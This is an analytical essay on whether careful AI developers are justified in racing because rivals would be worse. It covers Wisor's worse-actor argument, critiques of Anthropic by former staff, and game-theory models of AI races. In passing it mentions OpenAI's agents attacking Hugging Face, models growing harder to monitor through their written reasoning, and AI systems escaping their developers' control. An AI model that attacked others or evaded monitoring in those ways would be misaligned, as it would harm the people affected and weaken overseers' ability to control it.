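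### When a worse actor is a reason to act

Around 2000 the Canadian oil company Talisman owned part of a consortium in Sudan, where the government was spending its oil revenue on a civil war. Human rights campaigners pressed Talisman to leave, and it sold its share to an Indian company that was less likely to give in to such pressure. Oil production continued, and the Canadian government, which had regularly challenged Sudan over its abuses, lost influence there.

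The philosopher Scott Wisor (2014), in *The moral problem of worse actors*, uses this case to ask when people may do something bad to keep out someone worse. He thinks the problem arises only under these conditions:

1. A reasonably decent agent is considering an act that would ordinarily be wrong.
2. A less decent agent intends to do it if she doesn't.
3. The results would then be much worse.
4. She can easily and reliably foresee all this.
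5. Only one of them can do it at a time.

The bigger the difference in results, the stronger her case. Wisor thinks a big enough difference makes the act permissible, and a very big one can make it a duty.

Wisor rejects two simpler views. The first is that wrong acts are wrong whatever anyone else would do. Wisor replies with a version of George the chemist, whose replacement would be more zealous. He argues that if George's refusal led to a weapon that killed hundreds of millions of people, no plausible morality could ignore that. The second view is that only results count. Wisor imagines a commander ordered to kill 1,000 innocent villagers. If the commander refuses, his deputy will kill them and also break somebody's finger, so a person who looks only at results must tell the commander to lead the massacre to prevent the broken finger.

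Wisor therefore gives weight both to the act itself and to what would happen without it. But he thinks nobody can have a duty to commit the most terrible acts, even to prevent something worse. So even if the worse-actor argument justified building superintelligence, an engineer who could not bear to take part might do nothing wrong by refusing.

People often can't be sure that a worse actor would step in. Wisor advises weighing the possibility by how likely it is and how much difference it would make, though even a 40 percent chance can matter if enough is at stake. He knows that people abuse this kind of argument. Opponents of abolition in Britain said that other nations would take over any slave trade the British gave up. William Pitt, the prime minister, replied that the French were busy with a rebellion in their main Caribbean colony and that other countries lacked the capital. He also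 asked how anyone could ever end so great an evil if every nation waited for the whole world to agree. His first reply depended on the facts of the 1790s, but the second would have been just as good if the French had been able to take over the trade.

### What the less bad actor owes

Wisor thinks that keeping out a worse actor brings extra duties, because the reasons against the act still apply even when other reasons outweigh them. A person who fights off a violent attacker, by contrast, has nothing to make up for afterwards, because the attacker had forfeited the right not to be hit.

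One is integrity, by which Wisor means taking all of one's commitments seriously. A person with integrity does the bad thing reluctantly and sometimes refuses to do it. An oil company that stays in one or two brutally governed countries may be sincere about the good it does there, but it is probably insincere if it signs contracts with every brutal government it can find and each time mentions some unnamed competitor who would be worse.

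She should also condemn the act openly and say she would prefer that nobody did it, which gives other people a standard for judging what she does next. She should do the work as harmlessly as she can and press for rules that would stop everybody, so that fewer people face the same choice. She also owes a good share of the compensation to anyone she harms.

A frontier developer can carry out some of these duties. Amodei writes publicly about the dangers and asks for laws that would bind his own company. The duty of condemnation fits him less well, because he thinks building AI is good if people do it carefully, rather than a necessary evil. A developer can compensate people if its model breaks into their computers, but nobody would be left to compensate after human extinction. That gives the developer more reason to work for rules that would prevent it.

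Some philosophers doubt that decent people should take over such work. MacIntosh, in *The Sniper and the Psychopath*, defends the weapons industry with a story about a platoon pinned down by a sniper, who kills each soldier who runs out to rescue a wounded comrade crying for help. The others could retreat, but they can't bring themselves to abandon the wounded man. A psychopath in the platoon, who cares only about getting home, shoots him, and everyone else escapes. MacIntosh suggests that it can be better for someone without scruples to do what has to be done, because the others then don't have to compromise their morals. But in his story the selfish act also saves the most lives. Wisor is concerned with cases where the unscrupulous person does more damage than a decent one would, and careful AI developers believe they are in such a case.

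### Keeping a rival out or joining it

Wisor's last condition, that only one agent can act at a time, is the hardest for AI developers to meet. His argument applies only when doing the bad thing stops somebody else from doing it, and he explicitly sets aside cases where harms add up. If many dealers are selling guns to the two sides in a war, a decent dealer who joins in adds more guns without keeping the others out. Wisor also sets aside cases where hundreds of companies might dump waste in a river and any one of them could ruin it.

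So far AI looks much more like the arms trade than the single load of explosives. When Anthropic releases a model, OpenAI and Google try to release a better one rather than cancel theirs. A careful company may take some customers and researchers from its rivals, but it also gives them something to compete with and learn from.

Some jobs are exceptions. A company has only one chief executive and one head of alignment, so a careful person who takes either job does keep out a careless one. The argument is therefore stronger for taking such a job than for founding another company.

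Superintelligence might be another exception. Whoever builds it first could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to dominate all rivals, and use it to stop them from building their own. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a LessWrong essay, CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's behaviour that this is the company's real plan. Anthropic would race to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, use its lead to do alignment research, and then gamble on a "pivotal act", a step that settles how the transition to superintelligence turns out. CA23 considers the plan deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic's lead will probably be less than a month.

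A careful developer who succeeded in keeping careless ones out would have to take control over everyone else's choices. Many people who would trust Anthropic to test a chatbot would not trust it with that control.

### Amodei's defence

Amodei describes the strategy very differently in his November essay. He says the Race to the Top means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition to spread them, and he denies that it means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. So his case depends on changing how the other companies behave while they go on building, rather than on keeping anybody out.

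He first objects to the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks developers determine much of the risk by how carefully they train a model, how well they can look inside it, what safeguards they add against misuse, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

In his September essay, Amodei calls his approach a middle way. He argues that if careful people didn't build AI, humanity would lose the benefits or authoritarian powers would get the technology, but that building it too fast would be reckless. He therefore wants to show that a company can be careful and still succeed commercially. Rivals can adopt the safety methods it publishes. They also have to match its practices if they want to hire the same people, and sometimes to win the same customers. Detailed public reports on risk help everyone else oversee the industry. Amodei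 concludes that such a company could make the total risk from AI lower than if the company didn't exist.

He gives another reason that doesn't require rivals to imitate anybody. Carefully built AI may be among the best defences against AI that other people build carelessly or use maliciously. For example, a trustworthy model could find security flaws in a hospital's computer system before someone else's model breaks in.

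He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, but that leading also speeds up the field. In a footnote he adds that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. This weakens the case for leading, because a company that could get much of the influence from second place would speed up the field less.

Amodei also insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. In a policy paper, Anthropic hopes that democracies can secure "a commanding lead by 2028" and avoid a close race with the Chinese Communist Party. Who has the most capable systems in those years could matter enormously, since a government could use them to watch its citizens or threaten its neighbours. But this is a reason for some democratic country to lead, and Anthropic's American rivals could provide that lead without Anthropic. A lead also doesn't prevent China from building the same systems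 later, and Chinese companies that learn from American models progress faster when those models improve faster.

Amodei's promise to stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely fits the rest of his view, because a careful developer would have no advantage over a careless one if care made no difference to the outcome. But the promise doesn't cover the more likely situation, in which care helps and the danger is still very large. Amodei puts the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent and continues to build. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

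### A worked example

An invented example shows how much influence the defence needs. Suppose two companies are building advanced AI, and each has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the other. The chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1 - 0.95^2 = 0.0975,$$

or 9.75 percent. A third company now joins them. It is much more careful, with a risk of only 2 percent, but if the others carry on as before, the total rises to

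$$1 - 0.95^2 \times 0.98 \approx 0.116.$$

The third company is the safest of the three and has still made the world more dangerous. To make up for its own risk, it has to reduce each rival's risk to a level $r$ at which

$$(1-r)^2 \times 0.98 = 0.95^2, \quad\text{so}\quad r \approx 0.040.$$

Its example must therefore cut the risk from each rival by about a fifth, from 5 percent to about 4.0 percent. If only one rival pays attention, the risk from that rival has to fall to about 3.1 percent.

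| What the careful company does (all figures invented) | Risk from each rival | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 5% | 9.75% |
| Takes the place of one rival | 5% (one rival left) | 6.9% |
| Joins and changes nothing else | 5% | 11.6% |
| Joins and makes the rivals hurry | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| Joins and sets a fairly good example | 4% | 9.7% |
| Joins and sets a very good example | 3% | 7.8% |

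The second row is the case Wisor had in mind, where being more careful than the alternative is enough. In the rows below it, the careful company's own 2 percent matters less than its effect on the other two.

The calculation assumes that the three risks are independent. If the companies use similar methods, they may share the same undiscovered flaw, and a third company then adds less danger than the table suggests. In the extreme case, the third company would add no danger because it could go wrong only where a rival would have gone wrong anyway.

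Closing an existing company is also different from never starting it. If the careful company shut down, its rivals might use its researchers and chips to go faster. In this example, closing it lowers the total risk only if each rival's risk stays below about 6 percent. So a person could think founding Anthropic was a mistake and still not want it to close tomorrow.

### What could show that the example works

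Amodei says the influence is strong and that people underestimate it. The best-known example is probably the written safety policy. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. CA23, though mostly critical, grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

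But the order of events doesn't show who influenced whom. The British government had also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before a summit in November 2023, and the other companies might have written theirs anyway. Internal documents or testimony from the people responsible would be better evidence if they showed that a rival changed its practices because it was losing staff or customers to Anthropic. The evidence would be stronger still if the change put the rival at a disadvantage, such as a later release. Evaluators who work inside several companies could then check whether the new practices prevent accidents or only add paperwork.

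Competitors can also weaken a careful developer's standards. In 2025 OpenAI said that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic has since removed its commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) gives this as an example of competition weakening a safety policy. When a careful company weakens a promise, others may find it easier to weaken theirs, because they don't want to be stricter than a company known for its caution.

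It is also hard to check that the careful company is at 2 percent rather than 5. Anthropic has not had an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says this is partly luck. A handful of incidents is little evidence of which company is safer, just as one winter without a crash is little evidence of how safe a driver is.

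### The people who left

Jacob Coxon resigned because of the worse-actor argument, or at least because of where he saw it leading. He wrote that Anthropic's staff believe that "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) recounts that Amodei soon told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," and concludes that the two men disagree about who should be in control but hardly at all about the danger. That is a little unfair to Amodei, who also thinks that careful building can make the danger small.

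Coxon's criticism of Anthropic was more limited than his posts suggested. Mills (2026), in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would come next, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He had been there for only four months, so he may have missed earlier compromises or acts of restraint. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reports that Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

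Coxon also told Mills that Anthropic sometimes seemed to suffer from "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead. Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and later led a research infrastructure team, makes this kind of justification the centre of his own letter. He thinks the company's founders were sincere and its staff are unusually altruistic. But he argues that people who believe their company is the one most likely to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier for them to compromise on safety to do so.

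He sees the effect in the company's history. At first, he writes, Anthropic was unsure whether to do capabilities research. Later it meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually it came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Each step may have been reasonable given the one before, but the company ended up with a position its founders might not have accepted at the start.

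Zarkesh also thinks the argument gives Anthropic a motive to think badly of its rivals. The more Anthropic trusts OpenAI, the harder it becomes to justify its own speed. He felt this himself, and found that "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions". He thinks people at Anthropic are badly placed to judge how far OpenAI can be trusted, because they need a particular answer, though he doesn't claim that OpenAI deserves complete trust.

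This bias would affect both numbers the worked example depends on. Someone who overestimates the rivals' risk will overestimate the good that a careful company can do, and if distrust makes agreements harder to reach, the rivals' risk may actually rise. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic has sped up the race and that its hawkish views have hampered cooperation between companies and between countries. He also gives it a great deal of credit for its alignment research, its outside evaluators and the delay to its next model, and he thinks it could still do much good if it questioned some of its beliefs.

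Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026, writes that many safety researchers he knows feel that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. He chose to join METR, which evaluates AI companies from outside. He writes that an AI company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, and he doubts that politicians will slow the industry down while they can't see what it is doing.

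Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, goes further in his open letter *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026). He notes that each American company claims to be the only one that would deploy superintelligence morally. He rejects this because he thinks the evidence shows that none of them is prepared to build AI safely. If he is right, a developer could be more careful than its rivals and still not be careful enough. Bengio says that he himself minimised his colleagues' warnings for years because he needed to believe that his life's work was harmless.

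### Who should decide

The critics also have an objection that would apply even if Anthropic were as careful as it hopes to be. Coxon wrote that nobody should launch the final stage of AI development "from a private company's Slack", the chat program its staff use for work. Karpf (2026), who studies media and politics, agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He is willing to treat Amodei as the "less-bad-AI-guy", with a conscience and a real concern about the risks. But he doesn't want Amodei to set the pace, because even a decent person whose company is winning the race will tend to favour proposals that suit the company, and can revise them when they get in the way.

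Karpf uses Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators as an example. These are outsiders with desks at the company and nearly the same access as its staff. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf answers that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to. An evaluator who earns a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earn may eventually apply for a job at the company, and she will know this while writing her report. Karpf thinks the arrangement could end like the one between Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

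This is a good reason not to rely on voluntary evaluators, but Amodei doesn't propose to rely on them for long. In September he wanted governments to require the same access at every frontier company, and in November he outlined legislation that would cover risk assessments, audits and the speed of development. Karpf would probably reply that Anthropic shouldn't be drafting the laws that will govern it. But lawmakers need technical advice, and much of the relevant knowledge is inside the companies. They can get advice from several companies and from former employees without letting any one of them write the bill.

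If the public is to decide, a careful developer also has to accept decisions it thinks are mistaken. A legislature might choose a slower pace than Anthropic wants, or rules that incidentally favour OpenAI. A company that believes its rivals are worse can be tempted to resist such decisions, because anything that weakens the company seems to help someone less responsible.

### Reasons to stay inside

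Bengio concedes that people have real reasons to stay at the frontier companies, chiefly their access to far more information and resources than the public has. An outside researcher can study published models but can't examine one during training or object at the meeting where managers decide whether to release it.

OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows that an employee's influence lasts only as long as the employer allows it, whatever the reason for the dismissals. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that people who work on safety at the company "see risks before anyone else". Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Tomek Korbak had been investigating why OpenAI's newer models had become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. They fear that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid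 to speak. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Insiders are harder to ignore when they act together. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called for tools to slow frontier AI development as a whole, and its signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The request carried more authority because it came from people who were building frontier AI. If everyone who was worried had resigned beforehand, politicians could have dismissed the letter as the opinion of outsiders.

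How good a reason this is for staying depends on the job. Someone who finds dangerous faults in models, and whose managers act on the findings, may reduce the risk more by staying. The case is weaker for someone who makes the models more capable and hopes to influence colleagues informally. Benton's move also shows that people who leave can keep some access, because METR's staff can work inside the companies as evaluators. Bengio has an interest in the matter because he is recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal to develop AI that is safe by design.

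### Every developer can think itself the careful one

OpenAI began as an alternative to Google, and Anthropic as a more careful alternative to OpenAI. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, started xAI in 2023 after saying that a truth-seeking AI might be the safest kind. Even LawZero, which has no shareholders and isn't trying to build the same thing, is "running our own race", in Bengio's words. Each founder had reasons for distrusting the others, some of them good. But their efforts to keep AI out of the wrong hands have led to more companies building it.

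Only one developer can be the most careful, but any developer can use the worse-actor argument if somebody else would be worse. If five developers differ in how careful they are, four can truthfully say that somebody else would be worse, and the fifth may sincerely but wrongly believe it. So the argument would allow nearly everyone to build, including developers who are only slightly more careful than the worst.

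Selection is another reason to distrust a founder's low estimate of his own risk. Suppose ten groups are thinking of starting an AI company, and each would carry a 5 percent risk of catastrophe. They all misjudge it, some guessing 2 percent and others 10, and only those who guess 2 percent go ahead. Every founder will then think his company is unusually safe, when he has only underestimated its risk. Bostrom and two colleagues called this pattern the unilateralist's curse in 2016, and it affects honest people as much as dishonest ones.

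The developers also disagree about what being careful means. One may worry most about losing control of a model, another about China, and a third about a few companies having too much power, which might lead it to give its models away. Each can be the most responsible by its own standard. An outsider choosing between them would have to decide how much each danger matters, and more people than the staff of five companies should have a say in that.

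Some developers may still be more careful than others, just as some of the many drivers who think they are better than average are right. We test drivers because we can't rely on their opinion of their own driving. The equivalent for AI developers would be an outside examiner who can inspect all of them, publish the results and stop any that fail.

A developer can also show good faith by accepting limits that might help its rivals. Zarkesh praised OpenAI for publishing its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, which he saw as a possible basis for a joint slowdown. He feared that Anthropic would find it hard to do the same, because any such measure is open to reasonable objections. On 4 December 2026, in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but he also argued that the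 measure is easy to game. Both the offer and the objection are reasonable, and how people interpret them will probably depend on how much they already trust Anthropic.

A harder test is whether a developer would stand aside for someone more careful. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. Few companies have promised anything so generous, but under the charter OpenAI judges which projects qualify.

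## What happens when every developer reasons this way

When the front row at a concert stands up, the people in it see slightly better. The second row then has to stand to see, and so does everyone behind them. Soon the whole hall is standing, with sore feet and much the same view as before. They would all rather be sitting, even though each person had a good reason to stand.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), quotes this exchange and asks why coordination should be so hard for people who seem to want the same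 thing.

### Why both sides race

The usual answer is that they are in a prisoner's dilemma. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use one to set out the view they oppose, which is that a powerful country should try to build AGI before its rivals do. Two countries, A and B, each choose whether to race:

| | A holds back | A races |
|---|---|---|
| **B holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 0 |
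| **B races** | A gets 0, B gets 4 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

The numbers only rank the outcomes from best to worst. If A expects B to hold back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If A expects B to race, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Telling A's leaders that everyone would be better off if both held back doesn't help, because they already know that.

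Fear of a catastrophe might seem enough to stop them, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which players race however large the shared catastrophe is. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose A is certain that B will build a dangerous system if A doesn't. Whoever builds it, there is the same chance $p$ of a catastrophe that would cost A an amount $D$. If A gains $v$ from being the builder, it is comparing

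$$v - pD \quad\text{with}\quad -pD.$$

The catastrophe appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, even if $D$ stands for the death of everyone in the country. This is the weapons scientist's defence, now made by a government. It works only if B is certain to build and A's joining in makes the danger no worse. If racing makes both careless, or if B would stop when A stopped, then $D$ no longer cancels out, and it is by far the largest number in the calculation.

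### From prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt

Racing alone has the highest score in the matrix, 4. But a country with no competitor can still lose control of what it builds, and its lead may bring it less power than it hoped, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower that score to 3. They also lower the score for racing together from 2 to 1 because of the added danger. They raise the score for holding back together from 3 to 5, since countries that cooperate could also share safety research and make agreements that reduce the risk.

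| | A holds back | A races |
|---|---|---|
| **B holds back** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 3, B gets 0 |
| **B races** | A gets 0, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A should now do whatever it expects B to do. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. A hunter who thinks the others will leave does better to catch a hare.

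Making a shared race more dangerous is not enough to produce this change, because 1 is still better than 0. The game changes only when holding back together becomes better than racing alone. Lowering the score for racing alone to 2 would have the same effect as raising the score for cooperation to 5, so someone who doubts that diplomacy will work can still accept the stag hunt if they think a lone racer would probably lose control of its AI.

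How much trust does A need? Let $q$ be the chance that B holds back. Treating the scores as real quantities, which the authors do not intend, holding back is better for A if

$$5q > 3q + (1-q), \quad\text{that is,}\quad q > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

So A can hold back even if it thinks B will probably race. But if being left behind would be a disaster for A, scoring −10 instead of 0, A has to be about 85 percent sure that B will hold back before doing so itself. Two governments can agree that they are in a stag hunt and still race if they are afraid enough of coming second.

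### Four assumptions behind the case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions in the case for racing and dispute only two. They accept that people may be able to build AGI soon, and that a country's safety would depend on who gained a decisive strategic advantage from it.

Some critics of racing doubt that building AGI first would let a country dominate its rivals. Very advanced AI might let it dominate countries that have only today's systems, but probably not those one step behind. The leader would need a long lead, which rivals could shorten by stealing the model, training their own on its outputs, or sabotaging the leader's data centres. Defenders of racing answer that an intelligence explosion could turn a lead of months into an enormous one. The critics reply that the faster AI improves itself, the more likely it is that nobody controls it, and a country can't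 dominate anyone with a system it doesn't control.

They also doubt that the other side is racing. In 2025 they noted that governments were investing little in frontier AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that companies were giving many models away. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still see nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They add that the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China, which would be odd if the two countries were racing for survival.

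There is some evidence on the other side. In 2025 Eddie Wu, who runs the Chinese company Alibaba, announced that it planned to work towards superintelligence and invest more than $53 billion. This is a company's plan rather than a national programme, but that may not reassure American officials much. The doubt about whether there is a race also applies only to governments, since American AI companies are plainly racing one another, as their "code reds" show.

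Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons why a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. First, even if China isn't racing, it may start if it believes that the United States is. Second, a country that holds back can still use deterrence or offers of cooperation to stop its rival.

### How a race can defeat its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing to build superintelligence. They accept, as supporters of the race do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. They then ask what would happen if the United States tried to build it.

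China would understand the stakes as well. An American project close to success would threaten to make China's nuclear weapons useless, so China's leaders would have a strong reason to attack the data centres or chip factories before the work was finished. The United States could avoid this danger if China hadn't noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no race to win. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but the data centres are huge, and the Soviet Union had spies even inside the Manhattan Project. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the United States might well lose.

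Even if nobody attacked, the Americans would still have to control what they built, because a system that could defeat every other army could also defeat theirs. A decisive advantage requires AI to improve so quickly that no rival can keep up, which leaves very little time to work out how to control it.

If the United States controlled the AI it built, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over the Chinese, which would make a coup much easier. The country might therefore lose its democracy by entering a race meant to protect it from China.

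This argument is strongest against people who expect a decisive advantage. Most of it doesn't apply to someone who expects a large but limited advantage, since China would have less reason to attack and the winner would have less power to abuse. But a developer could then survive coming second, so there would be less reason to take great risks to come first.

Pre-emptive war is the least certain step. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless computing. They think an attack would become more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. They also describe less direct routes to war. A race would speed up the automation of weapons and leave less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear power might let AI decide when to launch.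 Many of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China and the United States could already go to war over.

### How teams trade safety for speed

The matrices treat racing as a yes-or-no decision, but developers can also race a little harder by being a little less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents an early mathematical model of this tradeoff.

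In the model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so safety slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. If $e$ is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if $e$ is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

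Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it. But it also adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster in the one case in $n$ where it would have won anyway. It stops cutting corners when the gain and the loss are equal:

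$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad\text{so}\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}.$$

(If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.) The authors work out similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Setting $\mu$ to 1, so that skill matters about as much as cutting corners, gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
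|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity usually make a disaster more likely and, more surprisingly, so does knowledge of teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader takes risks when it knows another team is close behind. But if skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats many others. With $\mu$ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent.

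Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. Fear of disaster should also help, because enmity, $e$, measures how much a team minds losing compared with how much it minds a disaster. Two companies that dislike each other but are terrified of extinction would have a low $e$. The exact percentages mean little, since nobody can measure enmity on a scale from 0 to 1. The model also doesn't let any team decide not to build, which is the option that matters most here.

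### When self-interest favours stopping

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add that option. In their model, two states can either pause or race towards superintelligence, and a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The authors base this figure loosely on surveys of AI researchers. They measure how bad the catastrophe would be against the benefit of winning safely, which counts as 1. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with fairly little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give the following results:

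| Cost of a catastrophe | What each state does |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Races, whatever the other does |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Pauses if it expects the other to pause |
| Above about 8.9 | Pauses even if the other races |

The middle row is a stag hunt. If the loser still gets 30 percent of the benefit, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so sharing the gains from AI would make a pause easier. A state that pauses can still win, and would then win safely, so the catastrophe doesn't cancel out as it did for a country certain that its rival would go ahead.

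When states are unequally capable, the leader may be willing to pause because it expects to win anyway, while the state behind races because it sees racing as its only chance to win.

Most people would say that human extinction is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. But governments act on what they believe, and they may not believe that extinction is a real possibility. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's view: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Roussel and colleagues concede that there seems to be limited room for a moratorium now, but they expect more in future, citing expert warnings, international summits and a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity. The poll shows that the public is worried, but it is weaker evidence of what the people who would have to sign a treaty think.

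Fudenberg and Koh study companies instead of states. In their model two firms develop a technology, each step adds to the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and a firm that stops can't start again. If each would see at once that the other had stopped, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then want to stop too. But both may go on until the disaster happens if it would take each long enough to learn that the other had stopped, or if each thinks the other is probably a fanatic who would never stop. Learning sooner doesn't always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

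A second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), is closer to pacing. Firms can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances steadily. When the danger is high enough, two firms that care only about profit can keep to the speed of safety research without any government requiring it. When the danger is low, they race, and in between they may do either. Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that can hide its best models for some months can build a long lead before its rival responds.

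This is consistent with the earlier finding that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, because the two models concern different kinds of knowledge. A company has reason to hurry when it learns that a rival is nearly as good, but it can relax when it learns that the rival has stopped. Ideally, then, an inspector would confirm that a company had stopped training without revealing how good its models were.

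### The best case for racing

Someone can accept all this and still want to race, as an example from Katzke and Futerman shows. Suppose American leaders think that if they build superintelligence, there is a 10 percent chance they will lose control of it. If they don't, they think there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it and either lose control of it or dominate the United States. They consider all these outcomes equally bad. They will then choose to build it because the risk is lower, even though they have no wish to conquer anyone.

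They may also doubt that any agreement would hold. Inspectors can find enormous data centres today, but better algorithms may eventually let a country build superintelligence without them. That country could then break the agreement undetected and gain an advantage over those that kept it.

Coming second could be terrible and permanent, because a dictatorship with superintelligence could watch everybody, and its victims might never get another chance to remove it. Semafor reported in January 2026 that Amodei wants democracies to outpace autocracies while taking care to avoid catastrophe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States take that care, because it could use some of the lead to work on alignment at the critical moment. Researchers may also need powerful models to learn how to make them safe, in which case slowing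 down would slow safety research too.

This is a serious case, and the argument about dictatorship is the hardest part to answer. The idea of using the lead to work on safety is weaker. Rendall and colleagues note that it requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking a war and then to want to slow down, and they see little sign that the current administration cares about alignment. A government that had just won by refusing to stop might find it hard to slow down afterward.

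Safety research doesn't gain much from speed either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. Tests for dangerous abilities also do little good if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails one. And many of the dangers require laws and treaties, which take time however good the models are.

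The paper declines to say what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race no matter what, which leaves the racers with a good argument in that situation. But leaders can't just assume they are in it. In the example, an agreement that brought the 20 percent below 10 would reverse the decision, and so would a race that made the Americans careless enough to push the 10 percent above 20.

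Threats are another way to stop a rival. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that the great powers deter one another from building superintelligence by being ready to sabotage any attempt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain time, but they worry that it could lead to missile strikes, perhaps on a data centre that wasn't being used to build superintelligence.

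### "I will slow if you do"

A developer who says he races only because others do should be willing to promise to slow down if the others do. In a stag hunt between two developers, such a promise can be enough to get both to slow down. If it is credible, the other developer knows that holding back will bring the best outcome for both.

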